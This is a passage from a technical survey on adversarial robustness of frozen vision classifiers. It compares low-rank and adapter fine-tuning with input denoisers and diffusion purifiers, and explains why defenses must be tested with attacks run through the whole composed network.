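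SAFT's lead over full training on ViT-B is less than half a point on 10,000 test images, too small to show which is better. On ViT-S and Swin-B, full training leads by 2.1 and 2.7 points, more than the "about 1%" in the paper's text. The tie on ViT-B also depends on the training loss. With MART, a loss that gives extra weight to misclassified images, full training reached 44.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, SAFT 40.5% and LoRA 38.0%.

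Wang and colleagues conclude that the low-rank constraint itself limits LoRA, but their results with DoRA suggest that this is only part of the explanation. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size of the weights separately from their direction. It still uses a low-rank update, but it reached 40.3% on ViT-B and CIFAR-10, closing more than half of the gap between LoRA and SAFT.

The collapse on TinyImageNet is even weaker evidence against low-rank updates. In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of comparison with ViT-B and got 18.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with plain LoRA and 22.1% with full training. They enlarged the images to 224 × 224 pixels, while Wang and colleagues used 64 × 64, and they also trained LoRA with a much higher learning rate.

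The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and low-rank updates are sensitive to it. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradients for the two matrices are then

for B: g(Ax)ᵀ, and for A: Bᵀg xᵀ.

B starts at zero, so A does not change in the first step, and B changes slowly if the entries of A are small. Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 for LoRA and 0.1 for full training. Wang and colleagues used the same basic optimizer but report a single rate of 0.04, so LoRA may have learned too slowly in their TinyImageNet runs. The two studies agree much better on CIFAR-10, where LoRA trails full training by 3.1 points in one and 2.5 in the other.

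### Whether the backbone must already be robust

All the models in the table above started from ordinary training, which Hua and colleagues had argued in 2023 is a poor starting point. They applied the same adversarial fine-tuning to two ViT-B models, one with ordinary ImageNet training and one trained adversarially on ImageNet with changes of up to 4/255. The table gives accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255.

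| What they trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary backbone | CIFAR-10, robust backbone | Caltech-256, ordinary backbone | Caltech-256, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 50.5% | 51.6% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Low-rank updates | 47.7% | 56.3% | 1.1% | 45.2% |
| Adapters | 29.1% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 46.5% |
| Deep prompts | 31.4% | 54.3% | 9.9% | 46.8% |
| Head only | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.5% | 48.2% |

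Full training beat every smaller update on both datasets when the backbone was ordinary, but most of the smaller updates beat full training when the backbone was robust. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories, even training only a new head was enough to beat full training. Much of that robustness came from the backbone, since the model still classified 32.7% of the attacked images correctly when its head was trained only on clean images.

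Ordinary pretraining on a larger dataset did not help. Hua and colleagues also tried a ViT-B from CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of images and captions. With low-rank updates, it reached 41.0% on CIFAR-10 and 4.9% on Caltech-256.

Despite these results, a small update may still be able to make an ordinary backbone robust. On CIFAR-10, low-rank updates came within 3 points of full training. The model that scored 1.1% on Caltech-256 had not learned the task at all, since it also classified only 1% of clean images correctly. Caltech-256 offered 57 training images per class, compared with about 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues also trained only about 0.6 million weights, using rank 16 and changing two matrices per block. That is an eighth of what Yuan and colleagues trained.

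Yuan and colleagues set out to make ordinary backbones robust with small updates. They compared the weights of an ordinary ViT-B with those of an adversarially trained one and found especially large differences in the scale and shift of layer normalization, which a low-rank update to the matrices can't easily imitate. Their FullLoRA therefore computes

Wx + BA · LN(x),

with a new, trainable normalization in front of each update. (The owner can't merge such an update into W.) It also adds updates to the layer that turns patches into tokens and to the classification head. On CIFAR-10, the extra locations raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.1% to 46.3%, and the normalization raised it to 46.9%. Full training reached 48.3%.

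The ImageNet test comes closest to protecting an existing classifier, because the backbone was originally trained on that dataset. FullLoRA reached 45.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.3% for plain LoRA and 47.4% for full training. Clean accuracy was about 74% with all three methods, down from 85.8%.

SAFT adds evidence about which weights matter. Wang and colleagues trained several versions of ViT-B on CIFAR-10, each time updating 5% of the weights but choosing them differently:

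| How they chose the 5% | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.3% | 11.9% |
| Largest weights | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.3% | 25.4% |
| Largest gradients on attacked images | 82.6% | 44.4% |

Every row has the same number of trained weights, so a small budget can't explain why the first three fail. Training just 1% of the weights, when they were the right ones, gave 40.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.2% for full training. An ordinary backbone can therefore gain nearly as much robustness from a small update as from full training, at least on CIFAR-10. However, finding the right weights requires a pass of adversarial training with gradients for the whole network.

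Wang and colleagues did not test robust backbones, so it is unclear how much SAFT would gain from one. Hua and colleagues found that starting from a robust backbone helped most on Caltech-256, where training images were scarce. They also used AutoAttack, but only on a robust Swin-B. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, low-rank updates reached 53.0% accuracy and full training reached 54.9%. Training the head alone against attacks before continuing with the rest raised these figures to 53.9% and 56.3%.

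The advice to start from a robust backbone is little help to the owner of an ordinary model. Someone must first adversarially train the entire backbone, and the owner must then give up the model they wanted to keep.

### Adapting CLIP with a few images per class

CLIP can classify images without a classification head. It converts the image and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", into lists of numbers called embeddings, then picks the class whose phrase embedding is most similar to the image's. Owners often adapt it with a handful of labeled images per class, which makes adversarial training harder. Learned prompts are one option. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) lists robust accuracy on ImageNet of up to 22.4% for adversarially trained prompts and up to 21.4% for adversarially fine-tuned encoders. Two studies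 from 2025 use low-rank updates rather than learned prompts.

In *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025) add rank-2 updates to all the weight matrices in CLIP's image and text networks. Their method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, carries one perturbation from step to step instead of starting a new attack for each batch, and adjusts it using the average gradient over the batch. The number of adjustments per training step, τ, controls the attack's strength.

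With 16 images per class and τ = 1, average accuracy under 20-step PGD over eight datasets rose from 10.0% to 39.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 84.5%. On ImageNet, one of the eight, raising τ to 10 brought PGD accuracy to 57.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 67.0%, from 73.4% without adversarial training. With one image per class, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell much more, from 70.2% to 42.9%, and PGD accuracy reached 22.4%.

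The test attack could change pixel values by only 2/255, a quarter of what Wang and colleagues allowed. The results are also surprising, because training against one perturbation shared by a whole batch gave strong protection against perturbations tailored to each image. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested with PGD and a single-step attack but not with AutoAttack, so a stronger attack could lower these figures considerably.

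Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, starts with weak attacks and makes them stronger as training goes on. The method measures how much room for improvement an attack has left:

c = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The first term estimates the largest increase in loss that any allowed perturbation could cause, and the second estimates the increase that δ already causes. When c is zero, the gradient offers no further improvement. Training stops each PGD attack once c falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.1 and declines to zero. The loss also penalizes differences between CLIP's embeddings of the clean and attacked images.

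The table compares the methods with four images per class. Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Dataset | LoRA on clean images | LoRA with fixed-strength PGD | DAC-LoRA | AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 95.2 / 29.2 | 82.6 / 61.0 | 94.2 / 72.9 | 95.0 / 89.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 63.7 / 6.7 | 37.6 / 19.5 | 55.2 / 31.4 | 59.6 / 44.5 |
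| Oxford Pets | 90.0 / 10.1 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 82.0 / 44.5 | 91.2 / 82.0 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 80.4 / 4.0 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 71.9 / 37.8 | 76.6 / 58.5 |

Umrajkar's paper gives the test perturbation as 8/255 in one place and 2/255 in another. The smaller value is probably the correct one, because the paper's robust accuracies for LoRA trained on clean images match those that Ghiasvand and colleagues measured at 2/255. When Umrajkar trained and tested DAC-LoRA at 8/255, accuracy under attack was 65.3% on Caltech101 and between 22.9% and 27.5% on the other three datasets.

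Training on fixed-strength attacks made the model collapse on Oxford Pets and UCF101, on both clean and attacked images. Hua and colleagues had seen low-rank updates fail in the same way on Caltech-256. DAC-LoRA avoided the collapse, which suggests that some failures of small updates on ordinary backbones come from unstable training rather than too few trainable weights. But Umrajkar changed both the loss and the attack schedule, so the comparison does not show which change prevented the collapse.

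DAC-LoRA's robustness figures also come only from PGD. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues, robust accuracy was typically 2 to 5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. The drop could be larger for models trained with a less conventional attack, as it was for the prompts that fell to about 1%.

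## Why a denoiser and its classifier are attacked as one network

Designers often train and test a denoiser only on adversarial images made for the frozen classifier. An attacker who knows about the denoiser can treat it as the first layers of a longer network and attack that network instead.

### The gradient through the denoiser

PGD needs to know how the loss changes with each pixel of the input x. Write z = D(x) for the cleaned image. The chain rule gives

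∇ₓ L(f(D(x)), y) = J_D(x)ᵀ g, where g = ∇_z L(f(z), y).

The vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the cleaned image, and the attacker gets it from the frozen classifier. J_D is the denoiser's Jacobian, which records how much each output pixel value changes with each input pixel value. For a 224 × 224 color image it would have about 22.7 billion entries, but the attacker doesn't have to write it out. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in training, gives the product J_Dᵀg in one backward pass through D. Salman and colleagues already send gradients back through the classifier into the denoiser to train it on the stability objective, and an attacker only has to continue the backward pass to the input pixels.

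An oblivious attack uses the gradient of the frozen classifier at x and leaves out the denoiser's Jacobian, J_D. It may therefore perturb x in directions that the denoiser suppresses and miss those it amplifies.

An image's distance to the decision boundary is roughly the correct class's lead in score divided by the length of that lead's gradient, g. Adding a denoiser D replaces g with J_Dᵀg, where J_D is the denoiser's Jacobian. This new gradient can be shorter or longer, so the boundary can end up farther from the image or closer to it. The denoiser can't bring the boundary closer if it never increases the ℓ2 distance between two images and its output D(x) is at least as far from the classifier's boundary as the clean image x was, because a perturbation of length ε then moves the denoised image by at most ε. Ordinary U-nets and diffusion models aren't guaranteed to meet these conditions.

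### A linear example

Consider an image with three pixels and a classifier that computes the score w · x, with w = (1, 10, 0). It answers "class A" if the score is positive. The image x = (1, 0, 0) has a score of 1, and the shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero has length

1/‖w‖ = 1/√101 ≈ 0.0995.

This perturbation is about (−0.0099, −0.0990, 0). Nearly all of it is in the second pixel, to which the classifier is most sensitive.

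Now we place the denoiser D(x) = (x₁ + 20x₃, 0, 0) in front of the classifier. If the second and third pixels of every clean image are zero, D leaves clean images unchanged. It also erases the second pixel, so the original attack lowers the score only from 1 to 0.99. An attacker who kept pushing in the same direction would need a perturbation of length 10.05 to succeed, about a hundred times as long as before, so the defense would look excellent in an oblivious test.

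The composed network, however, computes the score x₁ + 20x₃. Its gradient is (1, 0, 20), and the boundary is at a distance of

1/√401 ≈ 0.0499,

half of what it was without the denoiser. The new attack is about (−0.0025, 0, −0.0499). It would hardly affect the original classifier, which ignores the third pixel.

The factor of 20 is artificial, but a denoiser trained only on attacks against f could easily have this kind of error. Because f ignores the third pixel, those attacks never change it, so training never corrects how the denoiser handles it.

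The example also shows that a denoiser can help. With D(x) = (x₁, 0, 0), the composed score is x₁ and the boundary is at distance 1, ten times as far as for the classifier alone.

### Autoencoders on handwritten digits

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern in real networks. They used MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 grayscale images of handwritten digits, and attacked four small classifiers until each misclassified at least 99% of the altered images. For each classifier, they then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. It learned to turn adversarial images back into the originals and to return clean images unchanged.

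The autoencoders cut the error rate on the old adversarial images from about 100% to between 2.2% and 2.7% when the images came from attacks on the same classifier the autoencoder had trained with. Across classifiers, the error rate never exceeded 9.2%. Errors on clean images rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

Gu and Rigazio then attacked each autoencoder and its classifier as one network. The table shows the average distortion the attacks needed, computed from the squared changes to the pixels. A lower figure means a less robust network.

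| Classifier | Error on old attacks, with autoencoder | Distortion needed, classifier alone | Distortion needed, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Classifier built on an autoencoder | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional network | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

All four systems became easier to attack, and the convolutional network's figure fell by 60%. The values are approximate because the attack used one setting for a whole dataset instead of searching for the smallest perturbation for each image, but the drops are large.

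Autoencoders trained only to remove Gaussian noise gave a similar result. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, they reduced the error on old adversarial images to between 4.9% and 11.5%, but the combined networks were again easier to attack than the classifiers alone.

Gu and Rigazio suggest that an autoencoder has more blind spots because it is trained without information about the classification task. They concluded that robust networks need end-to-end training, so they trained new classifiers with a penalty on each layer's sensitivity to its input. This raised the distortion needed for a successful attack to between 0.102 and 0.107, but the method can't be used with a frozen classifier because it requires training a new one.

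### Larger denoisers and purifiers

The denoiser of Liao and colleagues is a test of the blind-spot explanation because it is trained by comparing the classifier's responses to clean and repaired images, and so learns what matters for classification. Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD through the released denoiser and classifier together. With changes of at most 4/255, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%, whereas Liao and colleagues had reported 75.2% under oblivious attacks of the same size. The attack could also make the system output any label the attacker chose, with a 100% success rate.

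A loss that involves the classifier isn't enough to protect against attacks on the combined network. Liao and colleagues computed their adversarial images in advance and didn't update them as the denoiser learned, so the denoiser never trained on images that targeted its own weaknesses.

Some defenses in front of a model include steps with no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded numbers the same. Attackers get around this with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step on the image but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient. The substitute is often the identity, which treats the step's output as equal to its input. Athalye and Carlini used BPDA against Pixel Deflection, a defense that replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image,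 and again brought accuracy to 0%.

BPDA can also make a defense look stronger than it is. In the linear example, replacing the denoiser's Jacobian with the identity gives the gradient (1, 10, 0), which is the oblivious attack's direction. The attacker would then find a perturbation of length 10.05 and miss the one of length 0.0499.

A recent purifier shows both effects. Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, train a network to carry adversarial images back to their clean versions in a series of small steps, with no randomness when the purifier runs. The version trained on PGD examples looks almost perfect in an oblivious test on CIFAR-10:

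| Test | Accuracy, classifier alone | Accuracy with purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Oblivious PGD | 0.04% | 92.2% |
| BPDA on the whole system | – | 13.3% |
| DiffHammer on the whole system | – | 1.2% |

The DiffHammer attack computes exact gradients through a substitute for the purification process. On CIFAR-100, the same design's accuracy fell from 52.9% under oblivious PGD to 0.4% under DiffHammer. Collaert and colleagues also built a random version that was more robust, which raises the separate question of what randomness contributes.

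### Attackers who don't know about the denoiser

Collaert and colleagues defend the oblivious test as realistic. They argue that many deployed systems use models with public weights, so an attacker can download the classifier and compute perturbations on it without knowing that the operator has added a purifier. They consider this setting especially important and white-box attacks too demanding to be the main benchmark for defenses.

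*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) uses similar reasoning. It tests a defense that blurs medical images and applies a median filter only against attacks made on the undefended model, and calls this standard practice in work on black-box defenses. This stretches the term "black-box" because, as Athalye and Carlini point out, a black-box attacker may know that a defense is in place and lack only its exact parameters. In their experience, defenses that fail in white-box tests also tend to fail in black-box tests.

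An oblivious test measures how well the system handles adversarial images made for the public model and never adapted to the defense. But this protection depends on attackers not suspecting a defense, and an attacker who only suspects one can attack more effectively.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, measured this with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Their attackers knew the model but not the defense, which was JPEG compression at quality 20 (lower numbers mean heavier compression). A set of attacks that included perturbations designed to survive qualities from 60 to 95 left accuracy at 70.6%. Adding a perturbation designed for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 58.5%. The attacker could do this without knowing the quality setting by allowing for a wide enough range.

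Knowing the defense helped the attacker much more. In another experiment, the model had to choose a product on a rendered shop page, and the attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255. With JPEG compression, the model chose correctly 40.0% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the compression, but only 8.3% of the time when the attacker optimized the perturbation through it. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drop is too large to be chance. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, and optimizing through the compression raised it to 53.3%.

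### Denoisers that weaken a robust classifier

If the classifier was not robust to begin with, adding a denoiser that fails under attack is mostly wasted effort. The result is worse if the classifier was already robust, because the denoiser can take away some of that robustness. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* calls this the robustness degradation effect.

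*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) provides independent evidence by retesting nine defenses that run an iterative procedure, usually an optimization, on each input at test time. Four of them (Alfarra et al., Hwang et al., Qian et al. and Shi et al.) clean the image before it reaches the classifier and use no randomness. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

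| Purifier | Classifier alone | With purifier, as first reported | With purifier, retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |
| Hwang | 49.3% | 52.7% | 43.8% |
| Qian | 7.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% |
| Shi | 0.0% | 51.0% | 3.7% |

The designers had reported that all four purifiers improved robustness. In the retest, neither of the two purifiers in front of robust classifiers helped, and one lowered robustness by 5.5 points. The other two helped a little, but their classifiers had so little robustness to begin with that the systems remained easy to attack.

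The other five defenses include random ones and ones that change the model's internal computation. Of all nine defenses, five were added to an already robust classifier, and Croce and colleagues found that four of these weakened it and the fifth made no difference. This makes sense because a robust classifier reacts weakly to small changes in the image, which leaves a purifier little to suppress. But the purifier can still amplify a perturbation or move an image toward another class, and an attacker can search for inputs where this happens.

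The paper on joint adversarial training gives two causes of the degradation. The first is training on fixed images made without regard to the denoiser, which is also the flaw in the linear example, where training never touched the third pixel. Training on images that attack the full system reduces the degradation but does not eliminate it. The paper attributes the rest to a training objective that neglects the denoiser's own adversarial risk, meaning the worst loss an attacker can cause through it.

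Its method therefore attacks the denoiser and classifier together throughout training. The attack searches for perturbations that change the classifier's internal features as much as possible, and the denoiser learns to keep those features close to the ones the clean image produces. The method also adds a pixel loss so that the denoiser works with other classifiers, whose features may differ. Only the denoiser's weights change. Several target classifiers degraded less than with earlier methods, but the method does not guarantee that they won't degrade.

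### Training a denoiser against the composed network

Despite the failures so far, a denoiser and a fragile frozen model can form a robust network. Suppose the denoiser D contains a robust classifier. D classifies the image, then outputs a fixed picture that the frozen model reliably assigns to that class. The composed network is then exactly as robust as the classifier inside D. No one would build this, since the frozen model would be redundant, but it proves that such a network is possible. Randomized smoothing also shows that the combination can be robust, because its certificate covers the denoiser as well.

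Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, trained a denoiser in the way the composed-network argument calls for. They kept the classifier frozen and solved

min over φ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(f(D_φ(x + δ)), y) + λ · d(D_φ(x), x) ],

where φ stands for the denoiser's weights and d measures how much the denoiser changes a clean image. Each training step runs PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, then updates φ. The second term helps preserve clean accuracy. Li and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10 but found it unnecessary on MNIST.

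The table compares this denoiser with Liao and colleagues' method and with adversarial training of the whole classifier. The attack is white-box PGD, with changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | MNIST clean | MNIST attacked | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 1.6% | 89.2% | 10.4% |
| Denoiser trained on precomputed attacks | 98.3% | 1.3% | 83.3% | 9.7% |
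| Denoiser trained against the composed network | 99.1% | 94.8% | 63.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial training of the whole classifier | 99.5% | 97.2% | 71.1% | 48.2% |

A denoiser trained on precomputed attacks offers no white-box protection, but one trained on attacks against the composed network comes within 2.4 points of full adversarial training on MNIST and 4.6 points on CIFAR-10. The classifier stays unchanged, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by almost 26 points, compared with 18 for full adversarial training.

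The accuracies under attack are upper bounds, and probably loose ones on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 images with the PGD settings they used in training. That attack left the undefended classifier with 10.4% accuracy, whereas undefended models usually drop to about zero at 8/255. A stronger attack would probably lower every figure in the last column.

They also ran an ℓ2 attack that looks for a small perturbation but sets no upper limit on its size. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy to 0.2% with the denoiser and to 0.0% with full adversarial training. These results are weak evidence about robustness, because an attacker who may change an image without limit can always change the predicted label. The 82.7% accuracy that the denoiser kept on MNIST under the same attack is more suspicious, because it suggests the attack got stuck.

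In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) search near each input for an image that a denoising network can reconstruct especially well from noisy copies. They argue that such images are near peaks of the data distribution, where classifiers make fewer mistakes. They report 69.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knows the noise samples, which are fixed in advance, but the attack uses approximate gradients. FlowPure's drop from 13.3% to 1.2% shows how much an approximation can miss, so PurSAMERE should be tested with a stronger attack.

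*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) adds noise and an edge-preserving blur before the classifier, then trains the classifier adversarially with both in place. Robust accuracy was at least 5.5% higher than without the front end under every attack tested, including a version of BPDA tailored to the front end. This shows that a front end can add to robustness when training covers the whole system. The gain doesn't carry over directly to frozen models, because this classifier learned to work with the front end.

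### The same argument applies to adapters

The chain-rule argument applies wherever the new weights are. A low-rank update also turns the frozen model into a new differentiable function, f(x; W + BA), and an attack computed against W alone can miss that function's weak points. The prompts whose robust accuracy fell to about 1% in tests by Eskandar and colleagues failed for the same reason as the denoiser of Liao and colleagues. Earlier attacks on both had left out the part that the defender added.

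Without its clean-image term, the objective of Li and colleagues is the one researchers use to train adapters against attacks, except that the trained weights are in the denoiser instead of inside the model. The two fields differ mainly in that researchers who train adapters against attacks normally run the attack through the whole network, while many who train denoisers do not. Comparing a typical adapter with a typical denoiser therefore mixes up the effect of where the trained weights are with the effect of how they were trained. On CIFAR-10, changing a denoiser's training but not its position raised its accuracy under attack from 9.7% to 43.6%.

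### When the two designs are the same

In one case, position makes no difference at all. Suppose that the first layer of the frozen model multiplies the image by an invertible matrix W. Then

W + BA = W(I + W⁻¹BA).

Applying a low-rank update to the first layer, (W + BA)x, is equivalent to putting the linear denoiser D(x) = x + W⁻¹BAx in front of the original layer W. The two systems give the same output for every image, so they have the same clean accuracy, gradients and robust accuracy.

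The condition is realistic. In a common version of ViT-B, a patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three color values each, or 768 values in total. The first layer turns these into a token of the same size, so W is a square matrix, and a trained square matrix is almost always invertible. Yuan and colleagues place one of their updates in this layer.

Turning a linear denoiser into an update is even easier, because it doesn't require an inverse. If D(x) = x + Mx, the first layer computes Wx + WMx, and the update WM has at most the rank of M. In the linear example, the good denoiser (x₁, 0, 0) and the rank-one update (0, −10, 0) to the classifier's weights both produce the score x₁.

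The equivalence holds only if the denoiser can output any numbers. Suppose the first layer halves a pixel value and an update adds 1 to the result. The matching denoiser would have to raise that pixel by 2, which it could not do if its output were limited to between 0 and 1, the range of valid pixel values.

### What still differs

A denoiser has to pass everything through an image, so if it gives two inputs the same output, the frozen model can't tell them apart. This helps when the inputs differ only by an adversarial perturbation, but hurts when the difference matters for the task. Lin and colleagues report that, on questions about text in photographs, one purifier lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points at the photographs' original resolution, but by 35.7 points when it first shrank them to 256 × 256 pixels. The shrinking erased small letters, which the model behind the purifier could not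 recover. An adapter can also learn to ignore details, but the model still receives the original pixels.

A denoiser is also limited to internal features that some image would produce. In ViT-B, a 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values, but its 197 tokens contain 151,296 numbers in total, so most combinations of features in the later blocks don't correspond to any image. An adapter in those blocks can create such combinations.

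Adapters can also act at several depths. Liao and colleagues found that a small error left by a denoiser grew from layer to layer of the frozen classifier. The denoiser can't stop this growth because it only changes the input. Adapters or low-rank updates in every block can reduce the error before it becomes large.

A denoiser can be as large and as nonlinear as its owner's budget allows. The update in the first layer of ViT-B applies the same small linear change to each patch separately, while a U-net can use the whole image when changing each pixel. A denoiser is therefore weak under white-box attack because it is hard to find weights that hold up when an attacker optimizes through the denoiser and the classifier together, not because it lacks expressive power.

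## Whether randomness in the denoiser changes the argument

Most of the denoisers that fail against attacks on the composed network are deterministic. A diffusion purifier instead adds fresh random noise to each image and removes it over many steps, so the gradient changes from run to run and takes a lot of memory and computation to obtain. One could therefore reply to the composed-network argument that the attacker no longer faces one fixed network with a gradient that is easy to compute. This reply holds only if the noise leaves fewer adversarial examples. If it just makes them harder to find, measured robust accuracy will fall as soon as someone improves the attack.

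### How a diffusion purifier works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses an existing diffusion model. The forward part adds noise to every incoming image, attacked or not, up to a chosen timestep t*, with the same noising equation as in one-shot denoising. The reverse part then removes the noise in many small steps instead of one. In the common discrete version, one step is

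x_(t−1) = (1/√a_t) · (x_t − (1 − a_t)/√(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + s_t · z,

where a_t = α_t/α_(t−1), ε_θ is again the network's estimate of the noise, z is fresh Gaussian noise and s_t sets its strength. Each step subtracts a little of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of new noise. The frozen classifier receives the final image.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as the noise grows, and concluded that noise washes out the perturbation. Too much noise also destroys the image, so t* has to be a compromise. For perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they stopped a tenth of the way through the full noising process.

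The theorem doesn't guarantee that the two distributions get close enough. At that setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or 43 gray levels, while the perturbation changes each value by at most 8. However, the perturbation shifts all the noisy copies in the same direction. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 8/255 in each has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about ten standard deviations of the noise. The noisy copies of the attacked image therefore remain clearly different from those of the original, and the reverse steps have to correct for the difference. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 shifts the copies by only three standard deviations.

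### Averaging over the noise

Write T(x, ω) for the purified image, where ω stands for all the random numbers in one run. If ω is fixed, the purifier and classifier form an ordinary composed network, and the chain-rule argument applies unchanged. But the defender draws ω after the attacker has submitted the image, so the attacker needs a perturbation that works for most draws. The target is the average

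F(x) = E_ω[ f(T(x, ω)) ],

where f gives the class scores. F is a fixed function of x, even though each run of the purifier is random. An attacker can still treat the system as one function, but that function is now an average over many networks. The averaging can provide real robustness, since a perturbation that fools the system under one draw may fail under another.

The gradient from a single run of the denoiser has a part shared by all runs and a part specific to that run. If an evaluation uses only one run, its attack may target weaknesses that disappear on the next run, making the defense look more robust than it is. Averaging the gradient over H independent runs preserves the shared part and shrinks the random part by a factor of √H, or about 4.5 for 20 runs. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

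Randomness also complicates scoring, because the same attacked image may fool the system on one run and not on the next. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports three trials on the same 60 images. With one purified copy per image, robust accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%. With the average of 50 copies, it was 55%, 57% and 58%.

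Counting an image as broken after a single unlucky run can also exaggerate an attack's strength. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack built for diffusion purifiers. DiffPure's published robust accuracy against it was 46.9%, but Du and colleagues got 61.6% when they ran the attack and scored 50 copies of each image.

### Exact and approximate gradients

The gradient through a purifier with n steps is a product of n Jacobians:

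∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J_nᵀ g,

where g is the gradient at the purified image. Standard backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with n. When Du and colleagues tried it on a long purifier, they could not get beyond 150 steps on their hardware.

Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backward instead of storing the intermediate results. The method is exact in theory but accumulates numerical errors in practice. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Its gradient is easier to compute but is for a slightly different purifier. Du and colleagues used gradient checkpointing, a standard technique for training large networks, which stores only the image between steps and recomputes the rest. This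 gives the exact gradient of the full purifier with constant memory, in about twice the time.

When Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with PGD, its robust accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients but only 46.8% with gradients through the shortened purifier. They found a similar problem with SODEF, a defense that isn't based on diffusion. With adjoint gradients, SODEF seemed to raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8%, but direct gradients showed that it had lowered accuracy to 49.3%.

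### Why the identity approximation misleads

The crudest approximation is BPDA with the identity. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared how several purifiers change a clean image. Blurring and JPEG compression left it nearly the same, but diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. They conclude that the identity approximates the simple methods reasonably well but diffusion poorly. Testing on clean images isn't enough to show that the identity is safe, since the denoiser in the linear example also left them unchanged.

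Wang, Zheng and colleagues also measured the effect on attacks. They created adversarial images at 4/255 using a small stand-in diffusion purifier, then tested them on purifiers the attack had never used. The table shows the share of images that fooled each system when the attack treated the stand-in as the identity function and when it used the stand-in's real gradient.

| Purifier under test | Fooled, identity | Fooled, real gradient |
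|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 64.0% | 91.2% |

With the real gradient, the attack fooled DiffPure four times as often. A direct attack on each purifier could do even better, because these images were made to fool the stand-in. Their success against other purifiers also shows that an attacker doesn't need to know exactly which purifier a system uses.

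The identity approximation can also lead designers to choose worse defenses. The purifier GDMP uses guidance to keep the purified image similar to the incoming one. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with two kinds of guidance. Under the identity approximation, all three versions had robust accuracies between 74% and 76%, and guidance improved clean accuracy. With better gradients, robust accuracy was 38.4% without guidance but 24.1% and 6.9% with the two kinds of guidance, because guidance preserved the attack along with the image.

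### How the reported robustness changed

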